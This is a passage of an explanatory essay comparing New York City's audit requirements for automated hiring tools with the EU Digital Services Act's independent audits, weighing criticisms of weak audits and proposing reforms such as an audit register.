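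The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The auditor gets access to the company's data and premises, can't have sold it related services in the previous year, and can't charge a fee that depends on the result. Unless the audit opinion is fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. The company must later publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential material.

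New York's law lacks both the right of access and the duty to respond. But an auditor under the Digital Services Act can conclude that a platform assessed its discrimination risks properly without calculating any disparities. The platform also chooses the auditor, as employers do in New York. Among these laws, only New York's requires anyone to publish rates for each group. A law that required those figures and included the European rules on access and follow-up would be stronger than either.

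### Whether weak audits are worth having

The argument against weak audits is that they reassure people who should stay doubtful. Early news stories said New York companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't sexist or racist, which the law has never required. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An applicant who reads such a claim may see no reason to complain, and an employer may stop checking its own results even though it still has a duty not to discriminate.

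Defenders can reply that a flawed public audit is easier to criticise than a private one. Gerchick and colleagues were able to find the faults they did because employers had to publish something. The city also improved its rules in response to comments. For example, it required employers to state how many people they couldn't classify, a number needed to calculate the bounds. The law created work for a new profession of auditors, some of whom have since proposed stricter requirements.

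The law may have had an unintended effect on employers. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided automated tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools protects applicants from biased ones, but it may also return applicants to human recruiters, whose decisions don't have to be audited under the law.

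Neither side has evidence about discrimination itself. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law makes it impossible to know whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. Finding out would require hiring records from before and after July 2023, including those of employers that published nothing.

The evidence so far favours the critics of existing audits. Researchers have documented misleading claims and empty data, and the benefits have mostly been what they learned from these failures. But the faults are fairly easy to fix, which is a reason to amend the law rather than repeal it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register each audit with the city before using a tool, keep old audits online, and state the tool's version and the dates of the data. They also want auditors to examine the cutoffs employers actually use.

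A register would still miss employers that decide the law doesn't cover them. The city could ask every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement of how much weight it gives the score. An employer could lie, but lying to a regulator is riskier than posting nothing.
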